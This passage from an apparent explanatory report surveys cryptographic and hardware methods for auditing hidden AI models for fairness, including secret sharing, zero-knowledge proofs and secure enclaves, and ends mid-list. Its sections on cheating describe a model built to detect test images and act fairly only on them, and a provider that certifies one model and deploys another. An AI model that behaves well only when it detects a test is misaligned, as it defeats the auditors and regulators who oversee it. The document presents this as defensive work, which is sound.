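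One common building block is *secret sharing*. To hide the number 7, the bank could pick a random number below 100, say 62, keep it, and send the regulator 45. The two shares add up to 107, which is 7 once both sides drop the hundreds, but 45 alone could stand for any number below 100. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares of them.

Multiplication needs some preparation. The parties first create shares of two random numbers, x and y, and of their product, z. To multiply the hidden numbers c and d, they reveal only the differences e = c − x and f = d − y, and then use

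c × d = ef + ey + fx + z

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, but other steps, such as checking whether a number is positive, need different techniques.

Another approach is *homomorphic encryption*, in which one party encrypts its numbers and the other computes on them without being able to read them, then returns a result that only the first can decrypt. In 2021, Segal and colleagues put the speed of the most general kind at a few hundred elementary logic operations per second. They favored protocols in which the parties exchange messages throughout the computation, which are much faster but send more data.

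### What the regulator sees

The computation gives the regulator a single bit (pass or fail) and a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a weight. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash together with the 5-point limit, the confidence level and the definition of fairness.

When a customer later wants a decision, the customer and the bank run a second secure computation, which gives the customer the decision and the hash of the model that produced it. The customer accepts the decision only if the regulator's signature matches that hash. To use a different model, the bank would have to forge the signature or find a second model with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do either.

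| Step | What the bank provides | What the regulator provides | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The model's architecture | A public key for checking its signatures | The architecture |
| Test | The weights | Test applicants, their groups and repayment records | Pass or fail, and the hash |
| Signing | Nothing | A signature on the hash and the terms of the test | Nothing new |
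| Customer's decision | The weights and the signature | Nothing | Nothing |

The regulator therefore learns the verdict but not any individual prediction. It also learns the architecture, because Segal and colleagues make the usual assumption that the protocol hides only the weights. The bank learns how many applicants the regulator is testing and may learn which positions in the list belong to which group, but it does not learn who the applicants are.

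Segal and colleagues also describe a more efficient version, in which the regulator learns whether the model was right about each applicant and counts the errors itself. For a yes-or-no loan decision, this reveals every prediction, because the regulator knows who repaid.

### Seven thousand test cases

The number of applicants follows from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. With m applicants from one group, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). If both groups' rates are within 2.5 points of the truth, the gap is within 5. For 95% confidence in both together, each group needs

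m ≥ ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 3,506

or 7,012 applicants in all. The formula in the paper also counts the model's possible answers, which matters for some other definitions of fairness and raises the minimum to 4,061 per group.

Even this is enough only if the model's measured gap is zero, because the measured gap plus the margin of error must stay within the limit. If the bank's measured gap were 4 points, the margin would have to shrink to 1 point, and the paper's formula would require about 101,500 applicants per group. The earlier figure of 5,300 is much smaller because it assumed error rates near 9% and 13%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rates. A regulator could use the earlier, less conservative calculation in the same protocol.

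If the regulator saw all 7,012 predictions in the clear, it might be able to train a small imitation of the model on them. A rival with that imitation could look for good borrowers whom the bank refuses, and a fraudster could use it to learn what to write on the application form.

Hiding the predictions protects the bank in a single test, but Segal and colleagues let the regulator query the model any number of times. Suppose the regulator fills one group with thousands of copies of applicant A and the other with copies of applicant B, and marks them all as having repaid. The model passes with a gap of zero if it gives A and B the same answer, and otherwise fails with a gap of 100 points. By comparing one applicant after another with A, the regulator could reconstruct the decisions the protocol was supposed to hide.

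A semi-honest regulator would not do this, but the protocol does not check that the test data are genuine. The bank takes part in every run, so it can at least limit how many there are.

### How the test performed

Segal and colleagues tried the statistical test on models trained on four image datasets, one dataset of incomes and one of recorded speech. Only two models passed at a 5-point limit and 95% confidence. One predicted people's gender from photographs of celebrities, and the other classified colored handwritten digits. A model trained on another set of faces had a measured gap of 1.2 points but failed because the test set was too small, though it passed when the limit was 7.5 points.

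They also trained biased models by showing them fewer examples from the smallest group. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%, but the gap rose from 0.7 to 3.4 points. The biased model failed even though its measured gap was under 5 points, because the sample could not rule out a gap above that. The test is suitably cautious, but a provider with a fair model may be unable to prove that it treats a small minority fairly, and that minority may be the group most in need of protection.

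The test is harder to trust when the provider knows the test data, since a model can memorize the right answers. To address this, Segal and colleagues had the regulator wait until the provider had fixed its model, then alter each image at random by rotating it, cropping it, blanking out parts or adding noise. On three image datasets, the fair models had gaps of 0.7 to 2.7 points on the altered images, and the biased ones had gaps of 3.3 to 34 points.

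They then built a cheating model designed to recognize altered test images and behave fairly only on those. Making it appear as fair as an honest model reduced its accuracy from 91.4% to 81.9%. A second attack used a detector of unfamiliar images, but the detector could hardly distinguish altered test images from new ones.

These results are encouraging but cover only two attacks, and Segal and colleagues could not determine exactly where to set the pass mark. The method also suits photographs better than loan applications, because a rotated face still belongs to the same person, whereas a small change to an applicant's income might change whether they would have repaid. Luck and colleagues conclude that the test data should be independent of both the model and its training data, or the certificate may not hold for new customers.

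### The cost of running a hidden model

Segal and colleagues estimated how much computation their protocol requires but did not measure its running time. By their count, running the model takes at least 191 logic operations per bit of the weights, and hashing takes another 48, so hashing adds about 25%. They consider the scheme sensible only where customers already get their answers through secure computation.

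Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) built and timed *VerifyML*, a system for the same pairing of a malicious provider and a semi-honest tester. Each shared number comes with a check value, the number multiplied by a secret key that the tester chose. A provider that alters a number has to guess the matching check value, and its chance of guessing correctly is roughly one in ten trillion. VerifyML protects the weights, but the tester sees the predictions and calculates the fairness gap itself, so the system would reveal all 7,012 decisions.

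A single prediction from LeNet, a small image model, took 94 seconds and 264 MB of traffic. ResNet-18, the largest model tested, has about 12 million weights and took almost 32 hours and 258 GB for one prediction. All but 5.5 seconds of that time was preparation that the parties could do in advance, such as creating the random products for multiplication. At that rate, the same two machines would need 25 years to make 7,012 predictions with ResNet-18, and the bank's model is about 600 times larger.

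Some systems are faster but assume that every party follows the protocol. PUMA, published in 2023, ran a language model with 7 billion parameters in about five minutes per output token for a short prompt. At that speed, one token for each of 7,012 applicants would take more than three weeks. PUMA uses three servers that must not collude, and a bank that might cheat could not run one of them because the protocol assumes compliance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) still describes encrypted inference as restrictive, because it is slow and often requires changes to the model.

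### Hiding each person's group

The regulator in Segal and colleagues' scheme knows which group each test applicant belongs to. Three years earlier, in *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) had tried to keep this information from everyone. In their scheme, each user's browser splits the sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, into two random-looking shares and sends one to the company and the other to the regulator. The two can then check the model together without either learning anyone's ethnicity. The regulator sees the users' other data but not the model.

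The protocol also produces a hash of the certified model. A customer who is refused a mortgage can challenge the decision, and the company and the regulator then recompute the decision with the certified model. A company that secretly uses another model risks being caught whenever the two models disagree.

Certification took less than a second on a laptop, and training a fair model took between 1 and 111 minutes, excluding some preparation. But the models were logistic regressions, a simple type with one weight per input, and none had more than 62 inputs. The security proof also assumes that the company and the regulator are semi-honest and do not collude. Segal and colleagues later dropped the assumption of an honest company and allowed any kind of model, but no longer kept the groups secret.

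Secure computation is much less demanding when it does not have to run the model. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) applied secret sharing to a recruitment platform's past decisions. The platform already knows whom its system ranked highly, so the protocol only has to combine those results with the candidates' hidden group memberships. A demonstrator processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes.

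In one design, a trusted third party asks candidates for sensitive data after the hiring decision, because candidates may not feel free to refuse an employer. The third party splits each answer into shares and deletes the original. It also creates dummy shares for candidates who decline, so the employer can't tell who took part. Because the third party briefly handles the raw answers, this design requires more trust than splitting them in the candidate's browser. A bank's supervisor could use a similar method to measure the gap in the bank's decisions between ethnic groups without collecting anyone's ethnicity, but the supervisor would have to trust the bank to report its decisions truthfully.

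### Hiding the regulator's questions

A provider that recognizes the regulator's questions can tailor its answers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find. In a test of 400 people divided equally between two groups, changing just two answers can hide one percentage point of the difference in approval rates.

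The proposed remedy is *private information retrieval*, which lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. The provider runs its model normally on a large agreed list of candidates, stores the answers in a table and commits to the table. The regulator sends an encrypted selection of entries, the provider multiplies the table by this selection without being able to read it, and the regulator decrypts the result. Because the provider does not know which answers the regulator will check, a provider that wants to cheat has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing than it would if it knew.

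The model never runs under encryption, so the method would work for the bank's 7-billion-parameter model. Each retrieval took from about 1 millisecond for a 128 KB table to 3.6 seconds for an 8 GB one. In a simulation with data on credit-card defaults, a provider trying to hide half of a 2.8-point gap in approval rates between men and women had to change 152 answers instead of 38. If the regulator already knew the true answers for 50 people, its chance of catching the provider rose from 20% to 36%, which is a useful improvement but still leaves a cheating provider more likely to escape than to be caught.

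The regulator still sees individual predictions, so the method mainly addresses cheating by the provider. In the retrieval scheme that Godinot and colleagues describe, the reply is an encrypted version of a whole column of the table, and the regulator holds the key. A curious regulator could therefore apparently read the neighboring answers too, although they say it learns only the answers it selects. The bank should insist on a form of private retrieval that also protects the rest of the table.

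### Encrypted checks on AI agents

Similar methods can protect the users of AI agents, which send emails, change files and take other actions on a person's behalf. An outside safety service may need to see the user's instructions and the agent's history to judge whether an action is authorized. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma et al., 2026) presents SealCall, a system that hides this material from a semi-honest auditor. A controller on the user's side condenses the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The auditor uses homomorphic encryption to score the list against encrypted examples of unsafe actions. The controller then decrypts the scores and allows or blocks the action.

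With 256 numbers and 16 examples, an encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, compared with about 19 microseconds without encryption. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall achieved an F1 score of 0.840, which combines the share of unsafe actions it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. It also blocked 11% of the safe actions. Encryption changed no decisions in the measured cases, so the errors came from the condensed description and the scoring method.

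SealCall is fast because it encrypts a short summary instead of a whole language model. It would not suit a regulator that suspects the provider, because the party under audit prepares the summary and decrypts the result. It also does not protect users from a malicious auditor, which could return a false score.

### A certificate for the bank

Under Segal and colleagues' scheme, the regulator would see a pass or fail result, a hash and the architecture of the bank's model. It could not copy the model, and a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would find little more than its own test data. The regulator could misuse the scheme mainly by running the test repeatedly with made-up applicants.

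The customer's part of the scheme fits lending poorly because it hides the application from the bank, which has to know who is borrowing and verify their income. Letting refused applicants challenge a decision, as Kilbertus and colleagues propose, would be more practical. Zero-knowledge proofs could also certify the model without a joint computation.

The bank has to trust that the software carries out the protocol correctly and that the regulator uses genuine applicants. The regulator doesn't have to trust the bank to report the test result accurately, but it has to trust that its applicants resemble the bank's customers and that the bank has not seen them. The regulator also depends on customers to check the hash or challenge decisions, since the certificate alone cannot show which model the bank uses after certification.

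## Zero-knowledge audits of hidden weights and training data

Secure computation requires both the bank and the regulator to take part throughout a test. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank does nearly all the work alone. It runs the regulator's test on its own machines and produces a file showing that it ran the test correctly on a particular hidden model. The regulator can check that file later without the bank's help.

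Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZKAUDIT, a system for zero-knowledge audits of both a model and its training data, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. They considered secure computation too expensive, roughly estimating that training an eight-layer image network under a protocol that withstands malicious parties could take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees.

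### Fixing the model in advance

Before any test, the bank has to settle which model the regulator is testing. It can combine the weights with a random string, hash the result, and send the regulator the hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that make this a commitment. It must be *hiding*, meaning the hash reveals nothing about the weights, and *binding*, meaning the bank cannot later produce different weights that match the hash.

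The random string keeps the committed file hidden. Without it, anyone could test a guess at the file's contents by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the published hash. Nobody can guess 14 GB of weights, but a single loan record is much easier to guess. Someone who knows a neighbor's address, employer and mortgage could try every plausible income until a hash matched. ZKAUDIT publishes a separate commitment for each training example, so each of the bank's loan records would need its own random string.

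### What a proof guarantees

Suppose the bank wants to prove that the model behind the commitment has error rates less than 5 percentage points apart on the regulator's 10,600 test applicants. A zero-knowledge proof of this statement has three properties.

*Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the regulator accepts the proof. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the bank cannot get the regulator to accept a proof of it, except with a negligible chance. *Zero knowledge* means that the regulator learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers define zero knowledge with a simulator, as they do for secure computation.

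Practical systems add a stronger form of soundness, which requires the prover to know the hidden data. Some set of 7 billion weights with a small gap surely exists, so the bank has to show that it holds such weights and that they match its commitment.

To produce the proof, the bank writes out every intermediate number of the calculation in a large grid. Fixed rules govern how the cells relate to one another. For example, neural networks constantly divide numbers and round the result, and the rule for dividing a by c and rounding to the nearest whole number b is

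2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

To divide 7 by 2, the bank enters b = 4 and r = 0, which makes both sides equal 16. Any other b would put r outside its range. For functions without a simple formula, such as exponentials, the input and output must appear together in a row of a lookup table.

The bank then encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. If the bank broke a rule anywhere, two polynomials that should be identical will differ, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. So the regulator only needs to compare them at a random point. With a degree of one million and about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. Checking a few points this way is far quicker than repeating the calculation.

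### ZKAUDIT's two stages

In the first stage, the provider proves that the committed weights came from honest training on committed data. The provider publishes its commitments to the training examples in sorted order. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the examples in training, because a provider that chose the order itself might plant hidden behavior in the model. Training starts from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of examples, the provider proves that it ran the model, calculated the change to each weight, and applied those changes. Finally, it publishes a commitment to the finished weights.

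In the second stage, someone who wants an audit sends the provider a function F. The provider computes F(data, weights) and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the data and weights it had committed to. For the bank, F would run the model on the regulator's applicants, count the errors in each group, and return "yes" if the gap is below 5 points.

As Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge, the first stage does not show that the training data are genuine. This is a large gap, because a bank could invent thousands of loan files, commit to them, and honestly train a model on them. Someone has to establish separately where the records came from and whether the bank processed them correctly before training. The word "trustless" in the paper's title is accurate for the calculation but too strong for the audit as a whole.

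### What Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested

ZKAUDIT was tested on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to about 3.5 million weights, and on a small recommender system trained on 900,188 movie ratings. The bank's model has 2,000 times as many weights as the largest of these classifiers.

Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for the full-size classifier, depending on the numerical precision. A verifier could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. At 328 seconds per image, proving a single pass through the largest image dataset, 15,557 photographs of skin diseases, would take one machine about 59 days. The researchers trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the complete runs. Some configurations came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training, at an estimated proving cost as low as $282.

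Proofs work with whole numbers, so the models had to use them too, which reduced accuracy only slightly. The classifier identified skin diseases correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% under ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on photographs of flowers and 0.6 on photographs of cars, and the recommender showed no measurable loss.

They also priced several audits:

| Audit | What it checks | Cost |
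|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 points | How an item ranks against 600 others | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 point | How an item ranks against 14,979 others | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a given work | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics on the groups in the same dataset | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the provider trains on altered inputs | $8,456 |

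The counterfactual audit is the most expensive because the provider has to prove two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that even this audit costs only 0.07% as much as the average audit of an S&P 500 company's accounts. The comparison favors ZKAUDIT because the counterfactual audit answers one question about a small recommender, while a financial audit reviews an entire company.

### What still leaks

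ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture, because the rules of the grid depend on it. The published commitments also show how many training examples the provider used, and the proofs show roughly how long it trained the model. A bank, for example, might not want a rival to learn how many loan files it has.

The audit's result is a more serious source of leaks because, as in secure computation, nothing protects it, and here it can be the output of any function. A function that printed the training data would be valid, and the proof would show that the bank had printed the data correctly. Less obvious requests can also do harm. For example, the copyright audit compares a given work with all the training data, so a curious regulator could submit a person's loan record instead and learn whether that person had borrowed from the bank.

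*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing language models, includes a similar test among its examples. The test measures how well the model predicts a single record, since unusually good predictions suggest that the model has memorized it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model leaks personal data, but an official can also use it to look up an individual.

Restricting answers to yes or no helps protect the bank's weights, which fill 112 billion bits, too many for anyone to extract one at a time. But seven such answers are enough to place a borrower's income in one of 128 ranges.

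### Who approves the question

In ZKAUDIT, the person requesting an audit writes the audit function, and the provider can refuse to run it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a provider to refuse a function that reveals its training data. A bank could also refuse a fairness test, so a regulator could accept this arrangement only if it had the legal power to overrule the bank.

Other designs divide the work differently. Under Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor chooses the measure and the range of acceptable results, and the trainer turns them into a *circuit*, the exact list of calculations that the proof will cover. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), the auditor makes a written request, but the audited company's software architect and engineer specify what the company will prove. The auditor then has to check that the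 proved statement matches what the law requires. A bank that drafts the statement could easily choose a narrower one, such as that the gap is small among applicants with high incomes.

It would be better for both sides to approve the function, because the regulator knows which legal question it has to answer and the bank is more likely to notice what an unusual function would expose. They could agree on a published list of standard functions, such as a pass-or-fail test of the error gap with at least 5,000 people in each group, and leave disputes to a court. Any limit on the number of tests should apply to the total across all functions. An expert whom both sides accept also needs to read the circuit, since a mistake in it could make the proof meaningless or reveal more than intended.

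### Honest and malicious verifiers

The random point at which the regulator checks the bank's polynomials is called a *challenge*. In a proof with *honest-verifier* zero knowledge, the bank's secrets are safe if the regulator picks its challenges as the protocol prescribes. The regulator can then study the messages for as long as it likes without learning more. Zero knowledge against a *malicious* verifier must protect the secrets whatever challenges the regulator sends.

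In a simplified example, a polynomial's value at point 1 is the first number in the bank's grid, its value at point 2 is the second number, and so on. An honest regulator that picks one of 10⁷⁶ points at random will almost never land on one of these, but a malicious one can ask for the value at point 1 and read the bank's first number.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues formally prove secrecy only against an honest verifier, although they describe ZKAUDIT as secure against malicious adversaries. The two claims are compatible because ZKAUDIT's proofs are *non-interactive*. The provider derives each challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so the verifier cannot manipulate the challenges. This relies on the standard assumption that the hash behaves like a random function.

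A regulator should therefore check which kind of proof it is getting. If the proof is interactive and private only against an honest verifier, the bank must trust the regulator's software and staff to choose challenges properly. The bank can give a non-interactive proof even to a regulator it distrusts, and anyone who later steals the file learns nothing more. The regulator can also show a non-interactive proof to a court or another authority, whereas an interactive proof convinces only the party that chose the challenges. But even the strongest proof does not stop a malicious regulator from choosing an audit function whose output reveals private information.

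Some proof systems need a one-time setup, and anyone who learned the secret numbers used in it could forge proofs. ZKAUDIT uses a public setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

### A certificate that holds for new applicants

Soundness guarantees the bank's result only for the applicants in the test, but the regulator wants to know how the model will treat future customers. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six could, at least in some circumstances, certify a model whose behavior on the audit data did not carry over to new data.

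Their definition of a secure certificate deals with this directly. It assumes a malicious provider and an honest-but-curious auditor, and makes four demands:

- Completeness: a provider whose model has the required property in the whole population passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: the provider cannot change the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: an honest run of the protocol reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
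- Relaxed knowledge soundness: a provider whose model lacks even a slightly weaker version of the property fails with high probability.

The last demand has to be slightly relaxed because the auditor sees only a sample. Suppose the property is a true error rate of at most t. The auditor tests n people and passes the model if the measured rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. A pass then guarantees a true rate of at most t + 2δ. The chance of wrongly failing a model at or below t, or of wrongly passing one above t + 2δ, is in each case at most

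2e^(−2nδ²)

If the regulator will not tolerate an overall error rate above 15%, it can set t at 11% and δ at 2 points. With 10,000 applicants, the probability of passing a model whose true rate is above 15% is then below 0.001, and so is the probability of failing one whose true rate is below 11%. A model with a true rate between 11% and 15% could pass or fail.

Luck and colleagues' *commit-sample-prove* protocol fixes the order of events to keep the audit data independent of the model and its training data. The provider commits to its model, the auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population, and the provider then proves how the committed model performs on them. ZKAUDIT can follow this order because the provider commits to its weights before anyone sends an audit function. Liang and colleagues build the same order into their protocol.

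This protection requires the regulator to send its test applicants' records to the bank. The bank can keep them, so the regulator cannot safely use the same applicants again. Public test sets are unsuitable for the same reason. A supervisor with twenty banks would need a steady supply of new applicants with known repayment histories, and would have to disclose their finances to the banks.

The samples may also need to be large. If the bank's true gap is 4 points and the limit is 5, the pass mark has to be about 4.5. With error rates of 9% and 13%, the test would need about 74,500 applicants per group to keep the chance of wrongly failing this model, or of wrongly passing one over the limit, to one in a thousand each. The earlier figure of 5,300 allowed a 5% chance of error and did not ensure that a model with a 4-point gap would usually pass.

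Commit-sample-prove works for accuracy and fairness, which an auditor can test on new cases, but less well for claims about training, because the provider supplies the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could digitally sign their own records, and the provider could then prove that each record carries a different person's signature. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every kind of forgery.

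### What proofs cost in late 2026

The largest language model with a zero-knowledge proof of inference appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. The proof system, FlashProve, comes from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights (about 16 billion for Maverick) for each token. Another candidate for the largest is ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a DeepSeek model described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025).

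*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve with a new system, also called Sable, which proves inference for models with 32 billion parameters. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because they reveal some values from the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. An honest-but-curious regulator could do this by keeping the proofs it received. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

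| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also presents a much faster check. A provider can prepare its commitment in about 6 milliseconds, but each proof reveals a sample of the model's weights and activations to the verifier. A regulator that collected thousands of these proofs might be able to reconstruct much of the model.

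Llama 2 is the same size as the bank's model. At zkLLM's speed, proving 10,600 loan decisions would take one machine about 48 days. FlashProve would need about 27 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip if each application fit in 1,024 tokens, even though Maverick uses more than twice as many weights per token as the bank's model has. For 149,000 applicants, FlashProve would take about 16 days. These times are tolerable for an annual audit.

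By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a text. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot, but one token is enough for a yes-or-no loan decision. However, each proof covers an individual reply, so the regulator would see every decision. To keep the decisions hidden, the bank would need an additional proof that counted them and revealed only the result. Each proof also takes up 18.8 MB, so 10,600 of them would fill about 200 GB, fourteen times the size of the model.

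Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times without zero knowledge.

Both systems also replace the original model with a whole-number version that sometimes gives different answers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 differed at 13.7%. Loan decisions might differ less often, because near-ties are less likely between yes and no than among thousands of words. The bank should use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because otherwise the certificate would apply to a slightly different model.

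Mistakes in the proof software are another risk. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol sound, complete and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Anthropic tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not formally prove them correct.

Progress on proofs of training has been much slower. Nobody appears to have proved the complete training of a large language model in zero knowledge, and Liang and colleagues call it impractical with current techniques. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a modest image network, and another that takes around 100 hours to prove private training on a set of small images. Training a language model takes many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation.

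The closest anyone has come is proving fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller added set. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. Work of this kind has reached models of roughly 13 billion parameters. If the bank had used LoRA to adapt a public language model to its loan data, it could perhaps prove the fine-tuning, but not how the original developer trained the public model.

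Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving what the finished model does, so the computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. One audit they suggest calculates the difference in a model's average loss, a measure of its mistakes, between two groups, which is close to the regulator's question. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but that figure is the sum of separately timed parts, not the time for one complete proof.

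A proof about the finished model is enough to answer the 5-point question. A regulator would need a proof of training only for questions about the data, such as whether the bank used records it had promised to delete. Replaying parts of the training run may answer those questions with less computation, if the provider lets somebody see the data.

### Proofs as evidence of compliance

Several researchers want regulators to accept zero-knowledge proofs. Balan and colleagues propose a chain of them covering the whole life of a model, from the sources of its data through training and testing to individual answers and the deletion of personal records. Authorities under the EU's AI Act could then check each link. In 2025, nobody had built the whole chain, and no standard for zero-knowledge proofs was widely adopted. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*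 (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) surveyed the research with the AI Act in mind and found that it concentrated on inference. Much less of it dealt with data preparation and training, where legal questions about consent and copyright often arise.

ZKMLOps, a later compliance proposal by Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, centers on a case much like the bank's. A financial institution must show an honest-but-curious auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The institution commits to the model, the auditor approves a set of test inputs, and each proof shows that the committed model produced a given score from an approved input. The auditor then considers the proofs alongside the other evidence the law requires.

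Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the software on German credit data with a network of only 7,800 parameters. A proof took about 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. The network normally scores an applicant in 6.7 microseconds, so proving the score took about 110,000 times as long. This hardly matters for an occasional audit of a small model. For checking a constant stream of decisions, they recommend faster methods. Secure enclaves, for example, add little to the running time but require trust in the chip's maker.

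They also use the term *deployment integrity gap* for the risk that a company certifies one model and uses another. They compare this deception to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

The bank could close much of this gap by proving its real decisions too. A proof that takes 9 seconds, or even six minutes, would add little to a mortgage application that takes days. Alternatively, the bank could commit to each decision when it is made, and the regulator could later demand proofs for a random sample. If a secret second model had changed 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

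Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Such rules would presumably require a developer to account for how it used its chips, including for training. Proofs of individual answers could account for only part of that use.

A proof covers only a question chosen in advance, so a regulator that accepted proofs alone could not follow up on unexpected results. Proofs are best suited to routine, clearly defined checks such as the error gap, provided the regulator has the right to inspect the model more closely if it fails one.

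### What the bank would prove

Under commit-sample-prove, the regulator would see the bank's commitment, the architecture, and a proof that the gap is below 5 points. If the proof is zero-knowledge and returns only the verdict, the regulator could not copy the model or learn individual decisions. It could still misuse the process by submitting an audit function or a set of applicants designed to expose a borrower or a particular decision, so the bank has to trust whoever approves these inputs. The bank also has to trust that the proof software doesn't accidentally leak secrets.

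The regulator no longer has to trust the bank's calculation. It relies on the cryptography, the experts who read the circuit, and the setup if the proof system needs one. It also has to sample applicants who resemble the bank's future customers. Unless the bank also proves that its real loan decisions came from the committed model, the regulator has to trust that they did.

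## Audits inside secure hardware: the Attestable Audits prototype

A zero-knowledge proof hides the bank's weights, but the regulator has to send its test applicants to the bank, and producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. A secure enclave avoids both problems. The bank and the regulator each send encrypted files to a protected area of a computer, which runs the test and releases only the result. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with access to the machine.

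### From the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. Software cannot read the key, but the chip can sign messages with it or with other keys derived from it. The manufacturer issues certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so anyone who copies it gets only scrambled data. The chip also keeps other software on the machine out of the enclave, including the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides one computer among several customers.

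To record which software the enclave is running, the system hashes each layer before starting it. It begins with the *firmware*, the basic software that starts the machine, and adds each later layer to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next layer)

Changing a single byte in any layer changes the final record, called the *measurement*. The chip signs the measurement to produce an enclave report.

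A signed report could still be out of date. The bank could run the approved software once, save the report, and present it again after installing something else. To prevent this, the regulator sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the signature. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

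where the signing key never leaves the hardware. The regulator then makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026) sets out in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match the approved software, and the nonce must be the one the regulator just sent.

The report can also include a public key that the enclave created when it started. If the bank encrypts its 14 GB file with that key, only that enclave can open it.

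### Why the software must compile identically

The chip hashes the compiled program, but people review its source code. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. The hashes then differ, and a regulator cannot tell from the hashes alone whether the cause is harmless or a hidden back door.

A *reproducible build* fixes the compiler version and everything else that affects the output, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The bank and the regulator can each read the code, compile it, and compare the file's hash with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, the regulator could check only that the enclave was running the same program as last time, not that the program was compiled from the code they had read.

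Both sides also have to trust all the software whose failure could undermine the enclave, including the firmware and the program that handles the keys. This software is called the *trusted computing base*. A report identifies the software but does not show that it is free of mistakes. Someone still has to check it, which is easier when the base is smaller.

### How an attestable audit works

In June 2025, four researchers at the University of Cambridge applied these methods to AI safety tests in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit code and the test data. The audit then has five steps:

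1. A new enclave starts from a published software image, creates a pair of keys, and publishes a report containing the public key.
2. The provider checks the report, then encrypts its model for that enclave and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the audit code and test data.
3. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that stops the model and the audit code from interfering with the software that measures and signs.
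4. The audit code produces a single overall result. The enclave publishes it with a report that links it to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
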